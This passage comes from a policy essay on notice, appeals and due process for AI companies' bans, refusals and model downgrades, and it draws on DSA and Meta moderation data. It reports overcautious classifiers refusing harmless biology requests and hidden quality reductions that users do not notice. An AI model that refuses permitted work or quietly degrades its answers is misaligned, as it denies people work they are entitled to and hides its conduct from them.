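| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.6 | 3.3% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 3.5 | 10.6% |

In the last of these periods, bans rose almost eightfold and reversals about 25-fold, so an appeal became three times as likely to succeed. This could mean that Anthropic was making more mistakes, that its reviewers had become more generous, or that one faulty detection rule had banned a large group of users who then won their appeals.

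The totals are hard to interpret because Anthropic does not break them down by reason. They include both people who asked for malware and customers in unsupported countries. A reseller with 500 fake accounts adds 500 bans to the total and has little reason to appeal any of them, so the low appeal rate doesn't show that honest users mostly accepted their bans.

At least 11 million of the account bans in early 2026 were not appealed. If 1 percent of those bans were wrong, 110,000 mistakes would remain, more than twice as many as reviewers corrected. The published figures do not show whether the actual error rate is higher or lower.

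OpenAI publishes less. For the same six months, its *Trust & transparency* page lists 794 government requests for user data and 126,597 reports to the American clearinghouse for child exploitation, but no totals for bans, appeals or reversals. The company publishes its European figures in separate spreadsheets. In the letter accompanying the 2025 set, OpenAI explains that one piece of content can produce several recorded actions. The company also counts warnings as suspensions, so its suspension total includes people who never lost access. The ChatGPT users who complained about bans in November 2026 therefore had no overall reversal rate to compare with their own rejections.

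Refusals have no reversal rate because users cannot appeal them. Researchers instead measure false refusals with test questions or by counting blocks in ordinary traffic. *Constitutional Classifiers++*, a January 2026 paper by Anthropic researchers, reported that an improved classifier refused about 0.05 percent of ordinary traffic, or one request in 2,000. Anthropic's launch figure for Fable 5 was under 5 percent of sessions. The two figures are not directly comparable, because a session can contain dozens of requests and the Fable safeguards are deliberately broad. Anthropic has since cut the biology blocks and released newer versions, so the rate for its current model is probably lower.

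Both figures count every block, right or wrong, so they are upper limits on how often the classifiers block a request by mistake. Neither includes requests that the model declined on its own. They are also averages over all users, most of whom never ask anything a classifier might mistake for a dangerous request. One model in the protein-design tests by Weidener and colleagues refused nearly every request, so a biologist could be refused repeatedly by a system that refuses almost nobody else.

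### Why a reversal rate is not an error rate

Reversal rates can be misleading. Suppose an AI company bans 100,000 accounts, and 5,000 of the bans are wrong. A fifth of the wrongly banned users appeal, which makes 1,000 appeals. Of the 95,000 rightly banned users, 2 percent also appeal, which adds 1,900. Reviewers restore the accounts of 80 percent of the wrongly banned users who appeal and 5 percent of the rightly banned users who do. That is 895 accounts, or about 31 percent of appeals.

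The company could then report that 31 percent of appeals succeed. Only 5 percent of its bans are wrong, but 4,200 of those 5,000 wrong bans still stand, 200 after a failed appeal and 4,000 because the user never appealed. The 31 percent figure could therefore mislead readers into thinking that nearly a third of bans are wrong, or that the appeal system works well.

Changing the assumptions, still with invented numbers, makes the rate look even less useful.

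| Change to the example | Appeals | Appeals that succeed | Wrong bans that stand |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2,900 | 31% | 4,200 |
| Half of the wrongly banned users appeal | 4,400 | 48% | 3,000 |
| The company makes only 2,500 wrong bans | 2,450 | 20% | 2,100 |
| Reviewers restore only 10% of the wrongly banned and 1% of the rightly banned users who appeal | 2,900 | 4% | 4,900 |

The overturn rate rises when more wrongly banned users appeal and falls when the company makes fewer mistakes, although both are improvements. It is lowest when reviewers hardly look at the appeals. Anthropic's rates of 3 or 4 percent before 2026 could therefore mean that its bans were accurate or that its reviews were cursory.

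The design of a company's forms also influences how many people complain. On November 30, 2026, the European Commission made a set of promises by Meta legally binding. According to The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* (2026), Meta has four months to make it easier to report illegal content and to challenge moderation decisions. Users will reach the reporting tool in two clicks instead of 11 to 20. If simpler forms bring in different complaints, Meta's reversal rate may change even if its reviewers decide each case as before.

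### Complaints to social media companies

The DSA has produced the largest record of internal appeals. In the law's first two years, users appealed 165 million moderation decisions and platforms reversed 30 percent of them, according to the European Commission's *Two years of Digital Services Act allows 50 million content moderation decisions* (2026). In the blog post *DSA Appeals, By the Numbers*, Maynard calculated from the companies' reports that in the second half of 2025, the largest services fully or partly reversed their decisions in 17.7 million (39.1 percent) of the 45.3 million complaints for which they gave an outcome.

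These figures are good evidence that internal appeals can correct large numbers of mistakes. The companies made most of these reversals without being forced to by outsiders, and a company that restores something has usually decided that its first decision was wrong under its own rules. Some companies may have restored harmless posts because it was easier than arguing, but that is unlikely to explain millions of cases.

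The rates are much less useful for comparing companies. The online shop SHEIN reversed 93.5 percent of the complaints it decided, TikTok 46.2 percent, Snapchat 11.8 percent and YouTube 9.6 percent. TikTok's first decisions are probably not almost five times as bad as YouTube's. Maynard points out that services define a complaint differently, and a dispute over a product listing has little in common with one over a video. YouTube also took 1.5 million measures against users for "manifestly unfounded complaints", so it may receive more hopeless appeals or be quicker to call an appeal hopeless.

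Google Search received 17.8 million complaints in the same period and reported no outcomes. ChatGPT is now in the same legal category, whose members must publish their data twice a year instead of once (European Commission, *Harmonised transparency reports under the DSA bring enhanced clarity*, 2026). OpenAI's new reports may therefore show how many people complain but not how many of them were right. The standard templates that companies have had to use since early 2026 still leave problems. Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci (2026) tested the quality of the data from the eight largest platforms and titled their paper *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms*.

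Meta has given two very different error rates for its content removals, mostly because the rates use different denominators. In January 2025 Joel Kaplan, its chief global affairs officer, wrote that one or two of every ten removals the previous month might have been mistakes, as SmarterArticles' *A Chatbot Is Not an Appeal* (2026) recounts. Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) puts mistaken removals at less than 0.1 percent of all the content people produced, which amounts to hundreds of billions of items a quarter. Meta also reported cutting its mistakes in the United States by about half in early 2025, which may explain a smaller part of the difference. An error rate just under 0.1 percent would mean almost 100 million wrongful removals for every 100 billion items. Neither figure measures mistaken account bans.

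### Independent dispute bodies

Very few users in the EU who lose a complaint to a platform take it to one of the Digital Services Act's independent dispute bodies. Maynard counts 14,989 such disputes in the second half of 2025, about one for every 3,000 internal complaints that platforms decided. The bodies decided 7,770 of them and ruled against the platform in 85.5 percent of those. Maynard suggests that the strongest cases may be the ones that get this far, or that platforms may be too lenient when they review their own decisions.

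A less dramatic explanation is that the platforms often failed to send the evidence. Appeals Centre Europe made about 10,300 decisions between April 2025 and March 2026. In 72 percent of them, the platform had not supplied the disputed content, so the centre ruled for the user by default. If these default rulings count as losses, platforms lost 88 percent of the cases, close to Maynard's figure. They lost 59 percent of the cases in which the centre examined the content.

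The newest figures are worse for the platforms. Appeals Centre Europe received 43,000 disputes from October 2025 to September 2026 and overturned 74 percent of the decisions it could review, according to its *Transparency Report Reveals Extent of Scams on Social Media* (2026). That rate includes requests to remove somebody else's post, such as an advertisement for a scam, so it is a poor guide to a banned user's chances. In the year to March 2026, removal requests succeeded 63 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for people who wanted their own content back.

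Disputes over suspended accounts are the closest parallel to a chatbot ban, and the system has barely worked for them. By March 2026, Appeals Centre Europe had more than 5,000 eligible suspension disputes, but platforms had supplied enough material for it to review fewer than 150. Some platforms said they could not find the offending post, even though the user had given all the agreed details. Others sent the short biography from the user's profile, or argued that suspensions for repeated violations fell outside the law. The centre overturned 35 percent of the suspensions it reviewed, but that rate may be unrepresentative because platforms may have been more willing to send evidence that supported them.

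The process can work when the centre receives the evidence. TikTok had suspended a Romanian user for hate speech, but the centre read the post and found that it did not degrade anyone from a protected group. TikTok later reported that it had carried out the decision. More often, users who win never learn whether the platform carried out the decision, because platforms do not consistently report whether they complied. The European Commission's *Study on out-of-court dispute settlement under Article 21 of the DSA*, published in November 2026, lists information exchange and the implementation of decisions among five problem areas.

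Outside review might also improve a platform's first decisions, since a company that expects someone to check its work has a reason to be careful. The main evidence for this is a laboratory experiment that Lenka Fiala and Martin Husovec ran in 2018 and 2019. They recreated content moderation as a game and found that adding an external dispute process made the platform's decisions more accurate. But in the experiment, the external ruling bound the platform, and users paid a significant fee that they got back only if they won.

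The EU adopted neither condition. Sullivan, Shipp and Badiei (2026) point out in *The Overlooked Issue Undercutting EU’s Out-of-Court Dispute System* that all eleven certified bodies are now free to users, while platforms pay regardless of who wins. Competition pushed user fees to zero, because users would leave a body that charged them for one that did not. Sullivan and colleagues argue that this rewards bodies for taking many cases instead of deciding them well. They work with an industry group whose members pay the bodies' fees, so they have an interest in the answer, but they are right that the experiment did not test the system Europe has.

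### Meta's bans and appeals run by AI

In March 2026 Meta said it would give AI a larger role in judging accounts and handling appeals. It later laid off thousands of employees, including some who had done this work, according to *Meta's AI moderation is wrongly banning accounts* (Constantin, 2026), which draws on New York Times reporting. That month Meta flagged Camille Hanson's accounts for fraud and deception. She ran an English-teaching business with her husband and had nearly a million followers. She appealed and lost a week later, with no further review available. More than 60,000 people have signed a petition asking Meta to explain its bans and let a person review appeals.

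Meta replied that its new tools make 13 percent fewer mistakes than human staff and catch 10 percent more violations, and that older tools had made the five bans the newspaper asked about. The new tools may well be better, but a relative improvement doesn't show how often they make mistakes. A 13 percent reduction could mean an error rate of 8.7 percent instead of 10 percent, or 0.87 percent instead of 1 percent. The comparison also doesn't address Fischman-Afori's worry that an AI reviewer may repeat the original mistake.

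Reviewing a post again can fail to reveal that someone other than the account's owner wrote it. Hackers took over the accounts of Athenia Rodney, who runs a Juneteenth celebration in New York, and Meta then deleted the accounts over alleged child exploitation material. If the hackers posted something prohibited, the software classified the post correctly, but Rodney was not responsible for it. Checking the post again would not help her, but hearing her explanation might. She sent identity documents, complained to a regulator and wrote to Meta employees on LinkedIn, but Constantin reports that nothing worked until the New York Times intervened.

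Other users describe similar experiences. Jasmine Ault, a marketing professional in Toronto, lost a 20-year-old Facebook profile in September 2026 and was told only that it did not follow the rules. Within minutes of appealing, she was told that the case was closed, and when she paid for better support she got another chatbot, according to SmarterArticles. The following month, Meta apologized for suspending the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against Donald Trump. Ströbele Romero (2026), in *Metas Willkür unterworfen*, reports complaints that unexplained bans often hit queer and progressive accounts. Journalists look for mistakes, so these reports don't show how common mistakes are, but they do suggest that publicity has corrected some bans that the appeal process did not.

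The Oversight Board has only begun to consider account bans. Its first decision on one, *Account Ban For Targeting Public Figures* (2026), upheld the removal of an Instagram account that had posted pictures of a female journalist with a bullseye over her face. The Board received more than 750 public comments, mostly from users who did not understand their own bans or thought they were wrong. Many said Meta had falsely accused them of posting child exploitation material. The Board could not take up their complaints because its rules do not let banned users appeal to it.

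Meta chose that case and the next one, which the Oversight Board's *Meta's Approach To Disabling Accounts To Be Examined in Authoritarian Profile Case* (2026) announced on December 2. The second account displayed Romanian fascist leaders in its profile picture, and its owner had not appealed. Neither case began with a request from a banned user, so the Board's work so far provides little evidence about whether outside review corrects mistaken bans.

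It provides better evidence about the opposite mistake. Meta had restricted the first account ten times in a year without promptly reviewing either of the threats against the journalist. Meta reviewed them only because she complained to employees she knew. Like the plaintiff in *Doe v. OpenAI*, she had information the company needed but no reliable way to get the company to consider it.

### Whether explanations change behavior

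Explanations could be worthwhile even if few appeals succeed, since people may follow rules better once they know which one they broke. Shagun Jhaver and several colleagues have tested this on Reddit, where volunteer moderators and automated tools remove posts that break each community's rules.

Jhaver, Bruckman and Gilbert analyzed a sample of 32 million Reddit posts for *Does Transparency in Moderation Really Matter?* (2019). They compared users who had received an explanation when their posts were removed with users who had not, adjusting statistically for other differences between the groups. Users who had received explanations were less likely to have later posts removed. Explanations from bots worked about as well as those from human moderators, which is encouraging for any company that would have to send millions of them.

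However, the study was not randomized. Moderators decided whom to write to, and may have chosen people who seemed willing to learn. Communities that explain their removals may also differ in other ways, such as having clearer rules. The statistical models can adjust only for differences the researchers could measure.

In a second 2019 study, *Did You Suspect the Post Would be Removed?*, Jhaver and colleagues surveyed 907 Reddit users a few hours after each had a post removed. Only 18 percent agreed that the removal was appropriate, 37 percent did not understand the reason, and 29 percent expressed frustration. Those who had read the community's rules or received an explanation were more likely to consider the removal fair and to say they would post again. The participants were volunteers, and the survey cannot show that explanations caused the difference. It also did not measure whether the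 removals were correct, only whether users thought they were fair.

*Bystanders of Online Moderation* (Jhaver, Rathi and Saha, 2024) used 85.5 million posts by 5.9 million people in two large communities over 13 months to compare users who had seen someone else receive an explanation with matched users who had not. The onlookers later posted and interacted more than the matched users. Matching makes the comparison fairer but cannot rule out hidden differences between the groups, and the increase in posting does not show that onlookers followed the rules more often.

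Together, the Reddit studies support giving short, automatic reasons, but none of them tested whether reasons help people overturn mistakes. The clearest benefit they found, fewer later removals, goes mainly to users who had broken a rule and could learn from it. A toxicologist whose lawful question is blocked by a classifier has no behavior to correct, so reasons would not help in that way.

### From public posts to private conversations

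Some of this evidence should carry over to AI companies. There is no obvious reason why automated explanations would help users on Reddit but not in ChatGPT, and a company that reconsiders millions of decisions will probably find some it should reverse. The reversal rates are a poor guide to what would happen with chatbots, because services covered by the same law reversed their decisions in anywhere from under 10 percent to over 90 percent of complaints.

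The finding about later behavior is also harder to interpret in private chatbot conversations. A Reddit user whose posts are no longer removed has probably learned the rules, and other people can read the posts to check. A chatbot user who stops triggering a classifier may have learned either the rules or how to disguise the same request. The benefit to onlookers disappears because nobody else sees the explanation.

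Reviewing a chatbot ban is also more intrusive than reviewing a public post. A moderator can often judge a post in a minute, and rereading it invades nobody's privacy. To judge whether a ChatGPT user was planning violence, a reviewer may have to read months of conversations, including what the user confided about their health or family. Some wrongly banned users will give up the account rather than allow that. In the invented example, a smaller share of them would then appeal and more wrong bans would stand, especially among people who used the chatbot for intimate matters.

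A user who appeals can consent to a reviewer reading their conversations, which especially helps an outside body. Appeals Centre Europe depends on platforms to send it a deleted post, but a banned Claude user can usually export their conversations and could hand them over. The company would still have to confirm that the export was complete, since a user might leave out the worst messages. The conversations may also contain private information about other people who haven't consented, as the reports about Jane Doe did.

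AI reviewers have the advantage that they can read a long history without another person seeing it. Many users might prefer that to review by a stranger, provided the software considers their explanation and does not just rerun the original test. Nobody has published a comparison of human and AI reviewers on appeals against chatbot bans, so it is unclear how much accuracy, if any, users would give up for the privacy.

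Some bans don't depend on what the user typed. When Anthropic bans someone over their location, or OpenAI over a linked account, a reviewer can check where the customer lives, or who else used the computer, without reading any conversations. Appeals against these bans may correct mistakes more reliably than social media appeals do, because they depend on facts that the user can often prove and the company could not easily know.

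Appeals also reveal less about dangerous users whom a chatbot company has missed. In the year to March 2026, 39 percent of the eligible disputes at Appeals Centre Europe came from people who wanted a platform to take something down. Almost nobody can make that complaint about a private chatbot conversation, except a victim who happens to learn of it. Douek's warning about learning mainly from appeals therefore applies even more strongly to chatbots.

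A random sample of all bans would include mistakes that nobody appeals, but someone would have to read the conversations of banned users who never asked for a review. Reviewers at OpenAI already read flagged conversations before they ban people for suspected violence, so a second reader inside the company would reduce those users' privacy only slightly. Sending the conversations to an outside auditor would reduce it more, and the users would have no say in it.

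## How much process each kind of decision could bear

Due process can require less procedure where less is at stake. The welfare recipients in *Goldberg* won a full hearing before their payments stopped, which no AI company could provide to everyone whose question a chatbot declines. But in *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court's majority pointed out that *Goldberg* was the only case in which the Court had required anything close to a trial. The *Mathews* test weighs three factors: the person's loss, the risk of a mistake that a safeguard could prevent, and the burden of providing the safeguard. The test doesn't bind AI companies, but a legislature could use it to decide which duties are worth imposing on them.

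### A single refusal

Losing one answer usually does a user little harm, because they can reword the question or ask another assistant. The chance of a mistake can still be high in subjects where companies apply strict safeguards. *BioFirewall* (2026) reports a test in which AI models had to screen 200 biological sequences for danger, half of them stand-ins for toxins and half harmless. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to examine 94, including 37 harmless ones. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 89, including 18 harmless ones, and Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. Real users ask far more harmless questions than dangerous ones, so these figures are not error rates for ordinary use.

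A reviewer who examined such a refusal would often find no malfunction to correct. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes a "safety margin" of very likely harmless requests that the classifier blocks anyway. Anthropic shrank the margin by rewriting the classifier's rules with expert advice and retraining it, which took several weeks.

Suppose a company has 1.2 billion weekly users, as OpenAI does, and each makes ten requests a week. If the company refused 0.5 percent of those requests, it would refuse 60 million a week. If a person spent five minutes reviewing each refusal, the reviews would take 5 million hours a week, or 125,000 people working 40 hours each.

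Ten requests is a low assumption. In July 2025, ChatGPT's 700 million users sent 18 billion messages a week, or about 26 each, according to an economics paper quoted in National Review. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* reports that people send 50 percent more messages a day six months after signing up than at first. The refusal rate is a guess. It could be ten times too high if other companies' filters are as precise as the one in Anthropic's January 2026 research, which blocked 0.05 percent of traffic. The company could also review only the refusals that users dispute.

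| Requests per user per week | Refusal rate | Share of refusals reviewed | Reviews per week | Full-time reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5% | All | 60 million | 125,000 |
| 26 | 0.5% | All | 156 million | 325,000 |
| 10 | 0.05% | All | 6 million | 12,500 |
| 26 | 0.5% | 10% | 15.6 million | 32,500 |
| 10 | 0.5% | 1% | 600,000 | 1,250 |
| 10 | 0.05% | 1% | 60,000 | 125 |

Reviewing every refusal would take thousands of people under any of these assumptions. Reviewing only disputed refusals might take anywhere from a hundred people to tens of thousands, depending largely on how many users complain. Volume alone therefore doesn't rule out human review on request.

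The stronger objection is that the review would cost more than the answer is worth. At $50 an hour for a reviewer, a five-minute review costs about $4. At the prices in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026), a request of 1,000 tokens with a reply of 500 costs about 3 cents. Even if two in five disputed refusals were mistakes and reviewers caught them all, each correction would cost about $10. The user would also get the answer hours late, though rewording the question might have produced one in a minute.

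At 3 cents each, software could reconsider all 60 million refusals for under $2 million a week, compared with $250 million for human reviewers. The second check would help only if it used new information, such as a sentence from the user explaining the purpose of the request. It would also give attackers another attempt. If a filter misses 10 percent of prohibited requests and the second check releases 5 percent of those the filter stopped, 14.5 percent get through. A company could reasonably accept that rate for erotic chat but not for biological weapons.

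### An unannounced switch to a weaker model

Users who unknowingly get a weaker answer may rely on it, and they have no reason to try again elsewhere. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that on a test called Agents' Last Exam, Fable 5 passed 22.8 percent of the tasks it handled itself, while the pass rate was 17.6 percent on the tasks its safeguards diverted to Opus 4.8. The two sets of tasks were different, so the switch may not account for the whole gap.

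The hidden safeguard that Anthropic first planned for Fable 5 would have been even harder to notice, because it did not involve another model. Interconnects' *Claude Fable 5 and new AI safety fables* quotes the system card's statement that Fable itself would keep answering, but less effectively. Anthropic's methods included altering the user's prompt, steering the model's internal activity and using a lightly retrained version. A law that only required companies to name the model that answered would not have covered this, so the duty should apply to any deliberate reduction in quality.

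Software can tell users when they have been switched to a weaker model, so notice needs no staff. But according to Anthropic, a visible safeguard has to block more requests. Suppose a user with a harmless request loses an hour to a hidden downgrade but only five minutes to a visible one. Notice then saves time overall unless the visible filter catches more than 12 times as many harmless requests as the hidden one. Anthropic has not published that ratio.

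Telling the user the category of reason also takes almost no work when a classifier made the decision. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Anthropic promised developers that any flagged request would return a reason for the refusal. More procedure for each switch would add little, because a user who knows about a switch can challenge it or leave, much as after a refusal.

### Rejection from a vetted access program

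An organization that cannot get a model with fewer safeguards may lose contracts to one that can. Nobody outside the companies knows how often they reject a suitable applicant. These mistakes are probably easier to correct than mistakes in refusals, because the decision depends on who the applicant is and what work they do. Written evidence such as employment records, professional references and a description of the project could settle most cases without an oral hearing, as the doctors' reports did in *Mathews*.

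Applicants have already presented their case, so they mainly lack a reason for the rejection and a second look. The company could tell them that it could not confirm their identity, that their organization was ineligible, that it would not support the proposed work, or that the program was full. When Anthropic announced its biology program in June 2026, it planned to admit only a few researchers at first, so some suitable applicants may have only needed to wait. An applicant who hears nothing doesn't know whether to send more documents or reapply later.

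Suppose a company gets 10,000 applications a month and rejects 4,000, and half of those applicants ask for reconsideration. At two hours each, the work would take about 23 full-time reviewers. The risk to other people is a greater concern than staffing, because a wrongly admitted attacker gets abilities that the company withholds from the public. A second reviewer should therefore be able to grant limited or temporary access, not just full access or none. The company should also decide within weeks, since open-weight models may offer the same abilities within months.

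### An account ban

A ban can take away stored work, time already paid for and a tool that someone needs for their job, and one decision can affect many people. In *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*, a user called alpinisme wrote that about 70 employees of an agricultural technology company woke up to emails suspending their Claude accounts. Each email linked to an individual appeal form, so the user at first suspected that their own recent activity was the cause. The company's administrators had received no warning either. Nobody has confirmed this report, but if it is accurate, telling the administrators that the problem concerned the whole organization would have been a good start.

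In *Mathews*, the Court considered how long a wrongful loss might last when it weighed the private interest. Eldridge could have recovered the benefits he missed. An AI company can refund a subscription, but it can't undo a missed deadline. In *Pro account mistakenly banned on June 25* (2026), a ChatGPT subscriber complained of losing several days of study and personal projects while an appeal went unanswered. A time limit for deciding appeals would help such users more than an elaborate hearing months later.

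Companies can afford human review of appeals even though some ban millions of accounts. If a company banned a million accounts in six months and 5 percent of the users appealed, spending half an hour on each appeal would take about 24 full-time reviewers. Anthropic's actual workload in late 2025 was close to this assumption, but the company received far more appeals in early 2026.

| Bans and reviews in six months | Time per case | Full-time reviewers |
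|---|---|---|
| 1 million bans, 5% appealed (assumed) | 30 minutes | 24 |
| Anthropic's 52,000 appeals, late 2025 | 30 minutes | 25 |
| Anthropic's 398,000 appeals, early 2026 | 30 minutes | 191 |
| The same 398,000 appeals | 2 hours | 765 |
| Half of Anthropic's 11.4 million bans in early 2026 appealed (assumed) | 30 minutes | 2,740 |
| All 11.4 million bans reviewed | 30 minutes | 5,481 |

A large company could afford hundreds of reviewers, but reviewing all 11.4 million bans would be much harder to justify, since many of those accounts may have belonged to resellers and other organized abusers. The better general rule is therefore to review a ban when the account holder asks, and to let them respond before the ban when nothing is urgent.

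At $50 an hour, reviewing the 398,000 appeals would have cost about $10 million, or about $240 for each of the 42,000 bans Anthropic reversed. At the lower success rate of late 2025, each reversal would have cost about $765. These rough estimates count every reversal as correct and ignore the harm that a wrongly restored user might do. Even so, a banned developer could easily lose more in a day or two than a correction would cost, although someone who used a free account to plan holidays probably would not.

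Companies also have some commercial reason to review bans carefully. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Misuse Enforcement May Weigh on Revenue Growth* (2026), customers who broke Anthropic's rules provided an estimated 5 to 7 percent of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026. A company loses income when it bans such customers, and it gains nothing by banning honest ones as well.

Outside review would add little to the workload if users sought it as rarely as they do in Europe. At the European rate of about one outside dispute for every 3,000 internal complaints, Anthropic's 398,000 appeals would have led to roughly 130 outside disputes. But outside reviewers would need the evidence. Under a policy it introduced with Fable 5, Anthropic keeps business customers' data from its most capable models for 30 days and then deletes nearly all of it. A company with such a schedule should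 preserve the records behind a disputed ban until the appeal is over.

### The user whose loss is not typical

Setting procedure by type of decision can overlook how much a particular person stands to lose, a weakness already visible in *Mathews*. The majority wrote that procedure should reflect the risk of error in "the generality of cases, not the rare exceptions". Justice William Brennan, dissenting, said the majority was speculating about what a typical disabled worker would lose. He pointed to indications that Eldridge himself had lost his home to foreclosure and his furniture to repossession, and that he, his wife and their children had to sleep in one bed.

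A toxicologist whose questions a filter blocks every day has a similar complaint, although each refusal is minor. A company could review the pattern of refusals once. After a certain number of refusals in the same category, the user could ask a person to look at the account and, if appropriate, adjust its safeguards.

If one in 10,000 of the 1.2 billion users asked for a review each month, and each took half an hour, the company would need about 350 reviewers. The same review could also correct a mistaken trust rating. On the most dangerous subjects, the company might still refuse to make adjustments for anyone whose identity it had not checked.

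### A graded set of duties

Companies can choose from five kinds of process, listed here roughly from least to most expensive: a notice in the chat that a rule or filter applied, a category of reason, automated reconsideration, review by a person, and review by an outside body. The table matches them to the decisions, with exceptions where an explanation would help an attacker.

| Decision | Notice and reason | Reconsideration | Outside review | Available now |
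|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single refusal | Notice in the chat; a category if a filter decided | Automated, except in the most dangerous subjects | Audits of samples, not single cases | Feedback buttons; reasons for developers at Anthropic |
| Switch or deliberate reduction in quality | Immediate label and category | Same as for a refusal | Same as for a refusal | Notice and model label at Anthropic |
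| Repeated refusals or a low trust rating | Category, and any rating that affects the user | One human review of the pattern | Only for serious losses | Verification programs for some organizations |
| Rejection from vetted access | Category and any missing evidence | A second person, within weeks | Perhaps, if the work depends on access | Application programs at Anthropic and OpenAI |
| Ban | The rule and enough facts to answer | A person who did not make the first decision, by a deadline | Yes | Appeals at both companies, with no promise of an independent reviewer |

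Developers already have something between feedback and an appeal. *Anthropic makes Fable 5's invisible safeguards visible after backlash*, a copy of the company's June 2026 announcement, mentions a "safeguard appeal form" for API requests. Anthropic said that reports would help it tune the classifiers, but it did not promise to reconsider individual requests.

Notice is easiest to provide when software separate from the model blocks or reroutes a request. When the model itself declines, the company can train it to say so clearly but cannot guarantee that the reason it gives is the real one. Notice is harder still when the model gives a partial answer, because there may be no filter record that anything was missing. A law should not penalize a company for every such omission, though it could forbid training a model to hide omissions.

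### The Santa Clara Principles

The best-known voluntary standard for social media also treats some decisions as more serious than others. Human rights groups and academics published the original in 2018 after meeting in Santa Clara, California. The Benton Institute's *The Santa Clara Principles on Transparency and Accountability in Content Moderation* summarizes its three parts: companies should publish the number of removals and suspensions, tell affected users the reason, and let them appeal. Fourteen organizations, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation and Access Now, wrote a longer version in 2020 and 2021.

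Under the new version of *The Santa Clara Principles*, a company's notice to a user should identify the content at issue, the specific clause it broke and how the company found it, and should remain available after a suspension. A person who played no part in the original decision should hear the appeal, consider any new information and explain the result. Companies should prioritize appeals against the most severe restrictions, such as suspensions. They may make exceptions to notice for spam, phishing or malware if they publish those exceptions.

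For chatbot bans, these standards would require more than the companies now promise. OpenAI's ban email of December 2025 was vague and did not cite a clause. Anthropic's published totals lack the breakdown by rule and country that the Principles recommend. The Principles fit refusals less well, because they cover actions a company takes against users' content or accounts for breaking its rules, and many blocked requests don't break any rules.

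### Whether a short notice is an empty formality

Supporters of due process might object that a notice in the chat gives only the appearance of fairness. *Challenging the Machine* (Landau, Dempsey and colleagues, 2024) recommends that government systems that decide about individuals give notice detailed enough for people to understand how the system reached a decision and what they would have to present to contest it. It also recommends that the agency be able to reproduce the decision, getting the same output from the same inputs. A notice such as "a biology filter applied" falls well short of that standard.

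This objection is convincing for a ban or a rejected application, because someone who knows only that they broke "our policies" cannot answer the charge. After a refusal, though, notice is mainly useful for helping the user get an answer some other way. A user who knows that a biology filter caused the refusal can remove an irrelevant file, try another model or apply for verification. A generic error message doesn't help with any of this. Landau and colleagues themselves accept that designers should decide how much contestability is enough for each field.

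Short notices can also help the company find its mistakes. Landau and colleagues advise agencies to monitor complaints, because a high rate may mean a system should be redesigned or shut down. If thousands of nurses reported the same filter, the company could fix it without deciding each complaint. Notice would become a formality if the company collected these reports and never changed anything, so an auditor should check what it did with them.

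### Whether modest duties would grow

Companies may fear that a small duty will grow into a large one, and the Santa Clara Principles offer some support for that fear. The first version made three short recommendations, while the second calls for more than 20 kinds of information about enforcement and covers advertisements and the hidden demotion of posts. The second version justifies the expansion partly by the companies' growing importance. It also warns that the Principles are not a template for regulation, but legislators could easily overlook that warning.

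The duties could also grow through the courts. The Fifth Circuit used platforms' existing appeals as evidence that Texas could require more of them. And because the *Mathews* test weighs the cost of procedure, it would justify more procedure as AI makes review cheaper. That might be reasonable if the cheaper reviews corrected errors, but a company could not know at the start how much procedure it would eventually have to provide.

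Expansion is not inevitable, however, since the Supreme Court declined to extend the *Goldberg* hearing in *Mathews* itself. Legislators could reduce the risk by listing the decisions that each duty covers and stating that a duty to label refusals does not imply a right to appeal them. They could also require a pilot program to measure how many mistakes a safeguard corrected and how much it cost to run before extending it to another kind of decision.
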